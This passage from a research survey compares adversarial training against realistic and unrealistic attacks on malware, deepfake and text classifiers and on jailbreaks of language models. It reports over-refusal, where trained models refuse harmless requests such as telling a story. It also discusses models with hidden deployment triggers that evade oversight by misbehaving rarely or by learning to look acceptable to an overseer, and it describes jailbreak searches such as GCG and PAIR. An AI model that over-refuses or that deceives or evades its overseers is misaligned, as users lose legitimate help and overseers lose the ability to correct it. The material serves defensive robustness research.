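Why did the answer depend on the task? Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest that an unrealistic attack helps if it moves examples in the same direction as the realistic one, and about as far. Let r be the change that the realistic attack makes to an example and u the change that the unrealistic attack makes. They measured how well the two line up with the cosine of the angle between them:

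$$\cos(r,u)=\frac{r\cdot u}{\|r\|\,\|u\|}$$

The cosine similarity between the two attacks' changes is 1 if the changes point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It averaged between 0.88 and 0.97 on the three botnets, about 0.9 on the reviews and tweets, and only 0.39 on Windows malware. In the botnet task, both attacks also made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443.

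These results fit the explanation but are weak evidence for it. The two text attacks were about as well aligned as the botnet attacks, yet training on one text attack gave only partial protection against the other. Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute this to coverage. TextFooler's examples were between 6% and 104% more spread out than DeepWordBug's, so they probably reached weaknesses that DeepWordBug's letter changes missed.

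A cosine of 0.9 between r and u may not be enough, because r can still have a sizeable component at right angles to u. If the cosine is c, that component is √(1 − c²) times as long as r. For c = 0.9 the ratio is 0.44, and a model that had learned to ignore only movement along u would still be exposed to this component. For c = 0.39 the ratio is 0.92.

In the malware task, the attacks differed in size as well as direction. Dyrmishi and colleagues divided the distance each attack moved an example by the distance to the nearest harmless file that the detector classified correctly. The average was 0.02 for PGD and 42.26 for AIMED. Learning to withstand such small changes might not have helped against AIMED even if the directions had matched.

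Where the study measured direction is also a problem. It used the input features for two of the tasks, and the model's internal representation only for text, taken from the last hidden layer, just before the decision. Any two attacks that flip a two-class decision have to push that layer towards the other class, so some alignment there is almost guaranteed.

A better test would change the direction of the training attacks and keep everything else the same. Dyrmishi and colleagues propose steering unrealistic attacks towards realistic ones but leave this for future work.

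### Restricting the adversary on PDF files

Tong and colleagues had already done something similar with PDF malware. Their main realistic attack was EvadeML, which inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a PDF, then checks that the malicious code still runs. They tested it on two detectors that use a file's structure (SL2013 and Hidost) and one that uses its content and metadata (PDFRate).

They also identified "conserved" features, which an attacker can't change without breaking the malicious code. SL2013 had 8 of these among its 6,087 features. They then repeated the feature-space training without letting the adversary change these 8 features. The table shows the percentage of 100 malicious files that EvadeML failed to disguise.

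| Detector | No adversarial training | Feature-space attacks | Feature-space attacks, conserved features fixed | EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate | 2% | 100% | not tested | 96% |

Preventing the adversary from changing a handful of features closed most or all of the gap on the structure-based detectors. The adversary could still edit thousands of other features freely, so many of its attacks presumably remained impossible. The restriction also reduced the harm to ordinary detection, which had been worst at very low false-alarm rates.

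This supports the idea that the adversary's choice of changes matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of their direction, because Tong and colleagues measured no angles. Making the training attacks more realistic isn't always enough. The version of MoEvA2 that obeyed the rules mostly changed features describing how often each byte value occurs, whereas AIMED also changed many features describing imported functions, so training on MoEvA2 left much of what AIMED does uncovered.

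### When possible attacks are too narrow

The comparisons so far favour possible attacks in one respect, because detectors trained on them were mostly tested against the same attack. When Tong and colleagues tried attacks that their detectors hadn't seen, the ranking reversed. MalGAN, which adds features typical of harmless files, always evaded most EvadeML-trained detectors but never evaded those trained on feature-space attacks with conserved features fixed. (MalGAN changed only the features, but an attacker could add the corresponding objects to a real PDF.) Another attack disguised keywords by writing them as numerical codes. The EvadeML-trained version of PDFRate caught about 30% of these files, and the version trained on unrestricted feature-space attacks caught all of them.

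*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in Android malware detectors trained only on possible attacks. Its attacker copies pieces of code from harmless apps into malware. The team trained seven detectors against an attacker with half of the available pieces, and this attacker then succeeded 8.7% of the time. With all the pieces, it succeeded 91.3% of the time.

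The variety of attacks mattered even when the available pieces of code stayed the same. McFadden and colleagues compared their own attack, which learns by trial and error, with an older one that keeps choosing from a small subset of the code. After detectors were trained on the older attack, the new one still succeeded 62.4% of the time. Training on the new attack reduced its success rate to 9.9% and the older attack's to 16.3%. It also did more harm to ordinary detection. The F1 score, which accounts for both missed malware and false alarms, fell by 5.6 points, compared with 3.1 after training on the older attack.

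An impossible adversary can therefore be useful for its breadth, provided that its changes include the kinds that real attackers make.

### Protection that failed in both directions

In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) found that training a Windows malware detector against impossible attacks gave broad but weak protection. The detector converts each program into a picture and classifies it with an image network. Because malware keeps changing, the detector retrains each month on a fixed set of older files and 500 recent ones.

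Their feature-space attack ran PGD on the picture and did not have to keep the program working. Their program-level attack, MalGuise, reroutes function calls in a program through instructions that do nothing, so the program behaves as before.

The team tried three versions of PGD training at each of two budgets. The table shows average results over five months, with ranges where there were several versions.

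| Training | PGD success at 8/255 | MalGuise success | Unaltered malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| PGD at 2/255 | 75.9–99.9% | 11.6–15.0% | 66.6–69.0% |
| PGD at 8/255 | 12.1–79.5% | 10.2–14.8% | 57.5–60.1% |
| MalGuise on recent files | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| MalGuise on old and recent files | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

PGD training did not reliably protect against MalGuise, and MalGuise training gave no protection against PGD. Raising the PGD budget from 2/255 to 8/255 did not consistently improve protection against MalGuise, but it lowered ordinary detection by about 9 more points. Li and colleagues suggest that the training made the detector less sensitive to differences that matter for detection, much like the digit classifiers in the previous section that failed to respond to meaningful changes.

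For a developer worried about altered programs, the 8/255 training made the detector worse for little or no gain. But the experiment could have missed a small benefit, because MalGuise succeeded only 12.9% of the time without that training and its success rate varied widely from month to month. The same attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on a different detector, where any protection would have been easier to see.

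Li and colleagues think the failure occurred because PGD spreads small changes over the whole picture, while MalGuise makes a few local ones. Their account fits the shared-direction explanation, although they didn't measure directions.

Training on possible attacks also harmed the detector here. Applying MalGuise to the older training files as well as the recent ones lowered the attack's success rate by only 2 more points, and the detector then missed more than two-thirds of ordinary malware. Training time also rose from 0.76 to 18.4 hours a month.

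### Deepfake attackers with limited knowledge

Deepfake detectors look for signs that software has generated or altered a face. Someone who uploads a fake image can change its pixels freely, so pixel attacks are possible here. The training adversary's white-box knowledge of the detector is unrealistic, since a real attacker may have to rely on a surrogate model.

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) tested this in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* with five detector designs and three attacks: PGD, the one-step method FGSM, and FPBA, which also disturbs an image's frequency patterns. They trained the detectors on one collection of faces and tested them on that collection and a new one. The table shows how often attacks succeeded, depending on whether the attacker built them on the target's detector design.

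| Training attacks | Same design | Different design | Same design, new faces | Different design, new faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| PGD, built on own design | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| PGD, built on several designs | 16.1% | 14.4% | 55.7% | 54.1% |
| FPBA, built on own design | 28.6% | 44.3% | 47.5% | 51.7% |
| All three, built on own design | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
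| All three, built on several designs | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

Against a detector trained on all three attacks, the attacker using a different design from the detector's surprisingly succeeded more often (20.1%) than the one using the same design (1.1%). This is probably because Serrano and colleagues built every test attack on the original detectors, before adversarial training. Even the best-informed attacker therefore had an outdated copy of the detector, so the 1.1% doesn't measure how well the detector would resist an adaptive attack, one aimed at the defence itself.

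On the new faces, attacks built on the same design succeeded more often after seven of the nine kinds of training that Serrano and colleagues compared. They suspect that the detectors had learned the particular traces that attacks leave on the training images. Some of the apparent harm may come from the measure, which counts every attacked image that a detector gets wrong, including those it would have got wrong without the attack. Their other measure, the relative reduction in attack success, shows a 10.3% improvement for PGD training, where the first shows harm. FGSM training did harm by both measures, raising the success rate from 53.0% to 66.1%.

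Training on more kinds of attack could also weaken the detector. On the new faces, training on FPBA alone lowered the attack success rate to 47.5%, whereas training on all three attacks raised it to 59.1%. Even on familiar faces, building the three training attacks on several designs instead of one raised FPBA's success rate against one detector from 7.3% to 21.4%.

Dilution may explain part of this, because attacked images always made up 20% of the training data. When three attacks were built on one design, each made up nearly 7% of the data, but when they were built on all five designs, each of the 15 combinations made up little more than 1%. The 15-combination mixture still gave the best protection against attackers who used a different design on familiar faces, cutting their success rate from 68.7% to 6.2%.

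## Relaxed red teaming: an adversary that may describe situations it cannot produce

Red teaming means attacking one's own system to find its failures. The training adversaries discussed so far all have to produce a specific input for the model, even if that input is a list of features that no working program could have. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed relaxing this requirement further, so that the adversary only has to describe a situation where the model would misbehave. Some of these situations could arise after deployment even though no one can construct them during training.

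### Triggers that nobody can build

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) uses Christiano's example of RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains those primes. Nobody had published them when Hubinger wrote, so no adversary could put them in a training example. But the model could recognise them if they ever appeared, by multiplying them and checking the result.

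Any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy could act as a trigger in the same way. For example, a model might misbehave only once the year is 2030. A developer can type a false date into a prompt, but the model could require stronger evidence, such as a Bitcoin transaction record long enough to have reached that year.

Another of Hubinger's triggers is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. In 2019 nobody knew whether a proof existed, so an adversary could not even show that the trigger was possible. A model with this trigger could have passed every test until someone published a proof.

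Testing on ordinary inputs gives surprisingly little assurance, even without a trigger of this kind. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably on n independent inputs, and the developer began by treating every failure rate as equally likely. Hubinger calculates the probability of at least one failure on the next m inputs as

$$\frac{m}{m+n+1}$$

After a million tests without a failure, a deployment of 10,000 inputs has about a 1% chance of at least one failure, and a deployment of 10 million has about a 91% chance. These estimates assume that deployment inputs resemble the test inputs, which is false if a trigger appears only after deployment.

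An adversary that searches for failures will find them faster than random testing, but it can still run out of time. Christiano imagined that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. The 20th would then take 12 days and the 30th 34 years. A widely used system could fail in ways the search never found.

### Christiano's two conditions

Christiano called the adversary's description a pseudo-input. One example is "The input contains the factors of RSA-2048." Without anyone having to find the factors, an overseer judges whether the model would misbehave on an input that fits the description, perhaps by examining the model's internal workings, and training penalises the model if it would.

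The notes *low vs high stakes alignment* use an example to argue that it is reasonable to let the adversary describe situations it cannot produce. If a model contains a rule to kill everyone when it sees the solution to a certain logic puzzle, a developer can object to the rule without being able to solve the puzzle.

Christiano set two conditions on the descriptions that an adversary may submit. It must still be fairly easy for a model to behave acceptably on all of them, and if there are any on which the model would behave unacceptably, the adversary must be able to find one of those easily.

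"Acceptable" is a low bar here. An honest mistake is acceptable, and so is failing to do anything useful. Christiano wanted a standard that would not make a hard task much harder, and Hubinger suggests the standard might include never deceiving people.

The two conditions are a good test of whether any relaxation is fair, including one that lets the adversary change pixels or hidden activations. When a relaxation breaks the first condition, good models fail along with bad ones, and training can lower the penalty only by damaging the model. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) give the example of an adversary that may replace an image with any other image. It can repaint a stop sign as a yield sign, so no classifier can do better than chance. A pixel budget large enough to turn a goldfinch into a pineapple is unfair for the same reason.

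When a relaxation breaks the second condition, the adversary may miss failures, so the developer can't tell whether the model is robust or the search was weak. This happened with the image classifier that seemed to keep 70% accuracy under changes large enough to turn every picture grey.

As with any relaxation, the adversary's options must also include the failures that matter. Descriptions can easily cover these failures, because the adversary can describe any input by quoting it in full. Small numerical changes often don't cover real attacks.

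To satisfy the first condition, Christiano would accept "an input that contains X" as a pseudo-input but reject "a distribution over inputs that would cause the agent to want to kill everyone". The second description assumes the failure it is supposed to reveal, so even the safest model would fail on it.

This restriction may not be enough to make the task achievable for the model. As a fallback, *low vs high stakes alignment* suggests a fast detector for catastrophic behaviour that may raise some false alarms. The detector relies on the hope that a model behaves unusually when it is about to cause a catastrophe.

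### Weighting situations by their probability

Hubinger proposed using probabilities instead of deciding in advance which descriptions to allow. Let C(M, x) mean that model M behaves unacceptably on input x. A pseudo-input α is a statement that is true of some inputs and false of others.

In Christiano's version, the adversary proposes an α and the overseer answers yes or no, so a far-fetched situation counts as much as a likely one. Hubinger instead approximates the probability that the model will misbehave in deployment:

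$$P\big(C(M,x)\mid x\sim\text{deploy}\big)\;\approx\;\max_{\alpha}\;P\big(\alpha(x)\mid x\sim\text{deploy}\big)\cdot P\big(C(M,x)\mid \alpha(x),\,x\sim\text{deploy}\big)$$

Here x ∼ deploy means that x is drawn from the inputs the deployed model will receive. The first factor on the right is the probability that the described situation arises, and the second is the probability that the model misbehaves in that situation. The adversary looks for the description with the largest product, and the overseer's estimate of that product becomes the training penalty.

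For any single description, the product is the probability that the situation arises and the model misbehaves in it, so it can't exceed the overall probability of misbehaviour on the left. A commenter on Hubinger's post pointed out that the two sides are equal whenever the best description covers every input on which the model misbehaves, even if it covers harmless inputs too.

Suppose a model will receive 10 million inputs, all of them text, and that the overseer makes these estimates:

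| Situation | Probability per input | Probability of misbehaviour in it | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input contains the factors of RSA-2048 | 1 in 1 million | 90% | 9 |
| The input is a very long conversation | 10% | 2 in 1 million | 2 |
| Someone has altered the hidden activations | 0 | 100% | 0 |

An adversary that sought only the highest rate of misbehaviour would submit the altered activations. Under Hubinger's weighting, it would gain nothing from submitting them, so it would submit the RSA factors instead. Training would then focus on a situation that no one can construct yet but that may well occur.

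If these situations are the only sources of failure and don't overlap, the true expected number of failures is 11, so the approximation is 2 too low. The adversary could correct this by submitting "the input contains the factors or is a very long conversation". But a broader description leaves more for the overseer to work out, since, as Hubinger remarks, the work still has to happen somewhere. If the adversary submits "any input at all", the first factor becomes 1, and the second is the same probability that the developer wanted to estimate.

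Taken literally, the weighting gives a developer no reason to train against an impossible attack for its own sake, because the attack has zero probability in deployment. The training would be justified only if it improved the system's behavior in situations that can occur.

The weights are only as accurate as the developer's predictions. If the RSA factors appear in 1 in 100 million inputs instead of 1 in a million, the expected number of failures falls from 9 to 0.09, and long conversations become the larger problem. If someone steals the model's parameters, altering its activations becomes possible. The formula also treats all unacceptable behaviour as equally bad, so a developer who fears one kind more than another would have to add a weight for severity.

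Attackers make the probabilities harder to estimate because they choose their inputs deliberately. Filan, in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, quotes an example that uses a hash function, which converts any text into a string of bits that looks random. The model misbehaves whenever the string for its input begins with 80 zeros. The chance of this is about 1 in 10²⁴ per input, so at a trillion inputs a day, the first failure would take about 3 billion years on average. The quoted passage wrongly describes this as common enough to occur in a large deployment. The weighting would make this trigger negligible unless an attacker learned of it and searched for a suitable input.

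### Whether the overseer can be trusted

Hubinger would have a single overseer find the pseudo-inputs, judge the model's behaviour and estimate the probabilities. The overseer would be a more capable system built from the model M itself, probably with people involved, at least at first.

That creates what Hubinger calls the recursion problem: if M is already misaligned, a system built from M may be misaligned too. One answer is to let an older, trusted version of the model check the newer ones. Suppose a model needs at least 1,000 training steps before it can fool its older self. The trusted version could check its successors before then. If it found unacceptable behaviour, it could locate the step where that behaviour began in about ten checks, halving the range each time. The developer could then retrain from just before that step.

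Even a completely honest overseer would still have to estimate how the model behaves on inputs containing the RSA factors without being able to examine any of those inputs. Hubinger thinks this may be feasible because the overseer needs to consider only triggers that the model can recognise. A more capable system built from that model should know about those triggers too.

Approving a good model is harder than rejecting a bad one. Suppose the developer will deploy a model only if the overseer is confident that its failure probability is below one in a billion. An overseer that can't understand a model will remain doubtful and reject it, whether or not the model is safe. To be approved, a model therefore has to be understandable as well as safe. Hubinger concludes that the approach has little chance of working without much better transparency tools, which are methods for finding out what a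 network is computing.

Training against the overseer's judgement could also defeat its purpose. One commenter on the post warned that a model might learn to look acceptable to the overseer, which would make its bad behaviour harder to detect. Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns, but replied that the check only has to work until a model becomes deceptive. Until then, Hubinger thought, the developer faces an ordinary overfitting problem that can be solved. That seems optimistic, since the developer would need to know that the model was not already deceptive.

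A commenter on Christiano's proposal argued that an adversary with enough information might find every way a model could fail, but the developer would still need a strong argument that it had found them all. Ordinary red teaming has the same weakness, and letting the adversary describe situations it can't produce doesn't remove it.

*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a paper from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano used to work, addresses a small part of the oversight problem. It compares two families of methods for estimating how likely a language model is to produce a particular rare token as its top choice. Importance sampling draws more of the inputs that are likely to cause the rare output, then corrects for the oversampling. Activation extrapolation starts from the network's activations on ordinary inputs and projects how often more extreme values would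 occur. ARC hopes such methods will help prevent rare but serious failures, including those of deceptive models. But the overseer in Hubinger's scheme would also have to recognise unacceptable behaviour, which is harder than recognising a single token.

Developers can also replace the verbal description with something they can compute. Jermyn proposed letting the adversary alter hidden activations, and others write fictional versions of dangerous situations. The sections on activations and stress tests cover these approaches.

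### People attacking an injury classifier

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of a less ambitious form of red teaming at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The adversaries had to write actual text, but it could be text that the system would almost never see in ordinary use.

The system's language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth, and a classifier rejected the new sentence if it seemed to introduce an injury. Anything at least as bad as a bruise or cut counted, including death. The team treated an undetected injury as a stand-in for a catastrophe. In normal operation, nobody would try to fool the classifier.

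Ziegler and colleagues first trained the classifier on 166,210 story excerpts, then added attacks in three rounds. Contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand. The language model GPT-3 then paraphrased successful attacks to produce 12,514 more. In the last round, contractors produced 4,904 examples with a rewriting tool. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. The contractors could also change the fourth sentence to one the story generator was unlikely to write, which made their task easier.

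To isolate the effect of the attacks, the team removed an ordinary excerpt from the training set for each attack they added, which kept the set the same size. The table compares the original classifier with the final one.

| Measure | Before the attacks | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
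| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 in ordinary stories | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless sentences rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Raters' preference for filtered text (50% means no loss) | 49.3% | 49.4% |

Training roughly doubled the time needed to find a failure and did not measurably reduce ordinary performance. The high rejection rate came from the threshold rather than the training. The team had set both classifiers to reject any sentence with a score above about 0.2%, where 100% means an injury is certain. This barely affected story quality because the generator could keep writing new sentences until one passed.

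The training had no measurable benefit in ordinary use either. The original classifier missed only two injuries, so there was little room for improvement. The team estimated that an injury would get through in about 0.003% of filtered sentences before adversarial training and 0.002% after it, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped heavily.

The team had also trained both classifiers on slight numerical perturbations of their inputs, a form of adversarial training it used throughout. The experiment therefore shows what human attacks added to that method, but not how much the perturbations themselves helped.

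In the interview with Filan, Ziegler connected the two kinds of measurement to two ways a deceptive model might escape detection. The model could wait for a clear sign that it had left training, and the attacks test for failures under such a change. Or it could misbehave at random, so rarely that training would probably never catch it. The failure rate on ordinary stories is relevant to this second case. Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing".

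The team later wrote that it had fallen well short of its goal and that its first announcement had been too positive. After about 40 minutes with the tool, one researcher found a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The final classifier scored the passage at 0.10%, low enough to let it through.

The doubling in attack time may also overstate the gain. The team suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the contractors' attack style, much as the deepfake detectors may have learned the traces of particular attacks. Many contractors reused simple tricks, and the team updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool. Smaller and more frequent updates might have forced the contractors to find new weaknesses.

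Another problem was that the instructions required contractors to lower the classifier's score while keeping an injury in the text, so the contractors mostly wrote borderline cases, such as a vague reference to a throat cut the day before. The classifier was therefore trained on few flagrant injuries in misleading surroundings. It also learned little from the borderline cases. At a 50% threshold, it labelled more than 99% of the held-out tool-assisted examples as harmless, though most contained injuries.

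The experiment also fits poorly with Christiano's first condition. A text can imply an injury in many ways, and a small classifier will miss some of them because it doesn't understand the text, so avoiding every failure was hard even for a model with no bad intentions. The team proposed switching to catastrophes that only a capable model could cause, such as hacking into a data centre. A model can avoid those by not doing them, so it is fairer to demand good behaviour in every situation an adversary can devise.

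A more capable model would probably have done better at the injury task too. One reader gave the exploding-eyes passage to GPT-3, which recognised the injury when told to work through the text step by step. But the researcher had written that passage to fool a different model, so a fair comparison, as the team replied, would measure how long people with the same tool needed to find a failure in GPT-3.

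## Perturbed word embeddings as training against jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. Developers can search for jailbreaks and train on the ones they find, but the search is slow and people keep inventing new ones. Continuous adversarial training avoids this search by altering the word embeddings of a harmful request. Developers hope the model will then also resist jailbreaks that people can type.

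### Why searching over text is slow

Each token, or piece of text, has an embedding that often contains several thousand numbers. An adversary with access to the inside of the network can change those numbers freely, but someone typing a prompt can only choose tokens from the vocabulary.

The best-known automatic search for typed attacks, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds a string of tokens to the end of a harmful request. The string usually looks like gibberish. At each step, GCG uses gradients to find replacement tokens that might help, tries 512 changes and keeps the best. Researchers often run it for 500 steps, so one attack takes about 256,000 runs of the model.

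R2D2 (Mazeika et al., 2024) trains a model on GCG strings. To save time, it takes only five GCG steps per update, but each attacked prompt still needs 2,570 forward and backward passes combined, compared with 20 for an attack on the embeddings.

### How the training works

Xhonneux and colleagues let the adversary move each token's embedding separately. If a prompt x has tokens v₁ to vₙ with embeddings E(v₁) to E(vₙ), the network receives

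$$E(v_1)+\delta_1,\;\ldots,\;E(v_n)+\delta_n \qquad\text{with}\qquad \|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon$$

Each altered embedding lies within a distance ε of the original, where ε ranged from 5% to 30% of the average embedding's length, depending on the model and method.

Let y be a safe answer and ŷ a harmful one, and let f_θ give the probability of an answer. The adversary starts from the unaltered prompt and takes ten steps of size α in the direction that makes the harmful answer more likely:

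$$\delta \leftarrow \delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log f_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta)\big)$$

The first of their two methods, CAT, then adjusts the model's parameters to minimise

$$-\tfrac12\log f_\theta(y\mid E(x)+\delta)\;+\;\tfrac12\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta)\;-\;\log f_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)$$

The first two terms, the toward loss and the away loss, train the model to favour the safe answer over the harmful one. The safe answer is always "Sorry, I can't do that." The third term, the utility loss, trains the model on an ordinary request x_u and its answer y_u. Seven of every eight training examples are ordinary conversations.

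In early experiments, the away loss tended to dominate and the model stopped answering harmless requests. CAT therefore gives almost no reward for improving the toward or away loss past a cut-off.

The second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model under attack with f₀, the original model, which sees the unaltered prompt:

$$h=\log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid E(x)+\delta)}{f_0(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{f_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta)}{f_0(\hat y\mid x)},\qquad \text{loss}=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

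The quantity h measures how much training has raised the odds of the safe answer over the harmful one. With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2, so training aims to multiply the odds by e², or about 7.4. Raising the odds beyond that increases the loss, which helps keep the model from drifting towards refusing everything.

### Protection against typed attacks

Xhonneux and colleagues tested five small models, each on 40 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. Besides GCG, they used AutoDAN, which evolves long prompts by mutating and recombining them, and PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request. All three attacks fall outside the ε-balls, so they test whether the robustness gained in training transfers to attacks the training didn't cover.

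The table shows attack success rates before and after training, along with two measures of utility. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions, scored out of 100. In MT-Bench, another language model grades open-ended answers out of 10.

| Model and method | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% | 69.4 → 67.3 | 8.1 → 7.4 |
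| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 25% → 0% | 12.5% → 0% | 40% → 0% | 69.4 → 67.2 | 8.1 → 7.5 |
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% | 38.9 → 38.3 | 5.8 → 4.6 |
| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 70% → 17.5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 12.5% | 38.9 → 37.5 | 5.8 → 4.6 |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% | 54.3 → 50.7 | 6.7 → 5.8 |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 75% → 5% | 60% → 0% | 87.5% → 10% | 60.3 → 56.7 | 7.3 → 5.5 |
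| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 43.2 → 43.0 | 6.3 → 6.0 |

GCG became much less successful on every model. The results for PAIR were mixed, with no improvement on Phi-3-Mini under CAT and little on Mistral. Training on one kind of typed attack didn't guarantee protection against another either. A version of Zephyr trained with R2D2 resisted GCG and AutoDAN completely, but PAIR succeeded against it 60% of the time.

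Some of these figures are unreliable. *MIXAT* (2025) ran PAIR three times against the same CAT-trained Zephyr model and got success rates of 42.5%, 17.5% and 5%. PAIR's rewrites vary by chance, and with 40 requests, each success changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points.

The 299-fold saving in computation over R2D2 is for CAPO. Xhonneux and colleagues counted 165.6 million passes for R2D2's whole training run, 553,000 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT, which makes CAT's saving about 708-fold. CAT's financial saving seems smaller, at about tenfold. *MIXAT* puts the cost of training Zephyr at $192 with R2D2 and $20 with CAT.

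### Whether the attacks made the difference

Fine-tuning on refusals might have made the models more robust even without an adversary. To check, Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma and Phi-3-Mini with CAPO's loss but no embedding attacks. GCG's success rate changed by at most 2.5 percentage points, which is one request. Training with a second loss function, also without attacks, did no better.

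By contrast, training Gemma with a one-step attack lowered GCG's success rate by 62.5 percentage points. Quite a crude search is apparently enough, at least on this model, although one-step training reduced utility slightly more than ten-step training did.

The size of the perturbation mattered more. The team trained seven Gemma models with different values of ε and β. Larger values of ε made models harder to attack and less useful, and at the extreme a model was very robust but scored zero on MMLU. (An appendix describes the trend for ε in reverse, apparently by mistake.)

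They also found a correlation of 0.99 (p = 0.0075) between how well Gemma models resisted embedding attacks and how well they resisted GCG. They suggest that embedding attacks could serve as a low-compute test of robustness to text attacks.

The paper doesn't state how many models the correlation rests on, but the figures imply four. In the standard test with four data points, the p-value equals 1 − |r|, so a p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a correlation of 0.9925. Three or five models would not produce this pair of figures. Four versions of one small model, tested with one attack, can't support a general rule. CAT's failure to protect Phi-3-Mini against PAIR goes against such a rule, and so does the failure of embedding attacks in prompt-injection training, which the next section covers.

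### Refusing to tell a story

Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model refused both "Tell me how to build a bomb" and "Tell me a story", but answered both when the request began with "Could you please". The harmful requests in HarmBench are phrased as commands, and the model had apparently learned to refuse commands.

Common benchmarks missed this because of how researchers run them. A chatbot wraps each message in a chat template, which marks where the user's turn begins and ends. Researchers usually use the template when they test safety but not when they test multiple-choice knowledge, so a model that refuses most requests in a chat can still get a good MMLU score. ARC scoring only compares the probabilities of the listed answers, so a refusal can't show up. MT-Bench does use the template, but its questions aren't phrased like HarmBench's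 commands.

To expose the problem, the team wrote 40 harmless commands, such as "Explain how to bake a chocolate cake". The R2D2 model answered 42.5% of them, while CAT-trained Zephyr answered nearly all. The team also asked 5,700 MMLU questions using the chat template. The original Zephyr refused none, the CAT version refused 217 and the R2D2 version refused 308, so CAT also caused needless refusals, but fewer than R2D2.

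CAT did worse on a harder test, XSTest, which contains 250 harmless requests designed to reveal over-refusal. *MIXAT* reports that the original Zephyr answered 98.8% of them, the R2D2 version 33.6% and the CAT version 50.8%. The same CAT model had answered 97.5% of the 40 simple commands, so a developer who used only that easier test would have concluded that CAT caused almost no over-refusal.

### Combining embedding and text attacks

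An embedding attack doesn't change the wording of a request, so CAT never trains on rephrased requests. *MIXAT* introduces a method, MixAT, that rewrites a harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten version. It does this for half of the training batches and perturbs the embeddings of the original requests in the rest.

The paper also reports results for models trained on each of the two kinds of attack separately, which helps to show what the impossible kind adds. These are the results for Llama-3-8B. The fourth column gives the share of 40 harmful requests for which at least one of seven kinds of attack succeeded.

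| Training | GCG | PAIR | At least one attack | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 67.5% | 90% | 98.0% |
| Embedding attacks (CAT) | 7.5% | 70% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| Rewritten requests | 52.5% | 22.5% | 70% | 84.4% |
| Both, applied separately | 20% | 25% | 37.5% | 32.8% |
| Both, combined (MixAT) | 22.5% | 2.5% | 25% | 40.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG attacks | 2.5% | 7.5% | 15% | 47.6% |

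Training on embedding attacks protected against GCG but not PAIR, and training on rewritten requests did the opposite. An attacker who can try several methods needs only one to work, so neither kind of training was much use alone.

MixAT answered fewer than half as many harmless XSTest requests as the original model, though the embedding attacks may not be the cause. One version of MixAT, trained on Zephyr, always perturbed rewritten requests and never the originals. Compared with training on rewritten requests alone, adding the perturbations lowered the share of requests that at least one attack could break from 77.5% to 12.5%. The share of harmless XSTest requests answered barely changed, from 94.0% to 93.6%.

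If that result holds up, training against an impossible attack gave a large gain with almost no downside. But it comes from one training run on one model, and XSTest scores vary a lot between runs. Three models trained with standard MixAT, differing only in random seed, answered 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8% of the requests.

MixAT trained in fewer steps than CAT and cost about $11 on Zephyr. Adding GCG attacks raised the cost to about $80, even though they made up only a tenth of the mixture. Preparing all the training attacks in advance on the original Llama-3-8B, instead of attacking the current version of the model, raised the share of requests on which at least one attack worked from a quarter to more than half.

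### A theory for a simpler model

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) examines why training on shifted embeddings should protect against typed attacks, and proves a result for a network much simpler than an LLM. Each prompt contains N worked examples of a linear regression problem, each a list of numbers and an answer, followed by a new list whose answer the network must predict. The attacker can shift each of the last M examples by up to ρ, which stands in for a typed jailbreak. The training adversary shifts the examples' embeddings by up to ε.

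Let R be the network's expected error under attack, and let σ₁, σ₂ and so on be the singular values of its embedding matrix, which measure how much the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. Then

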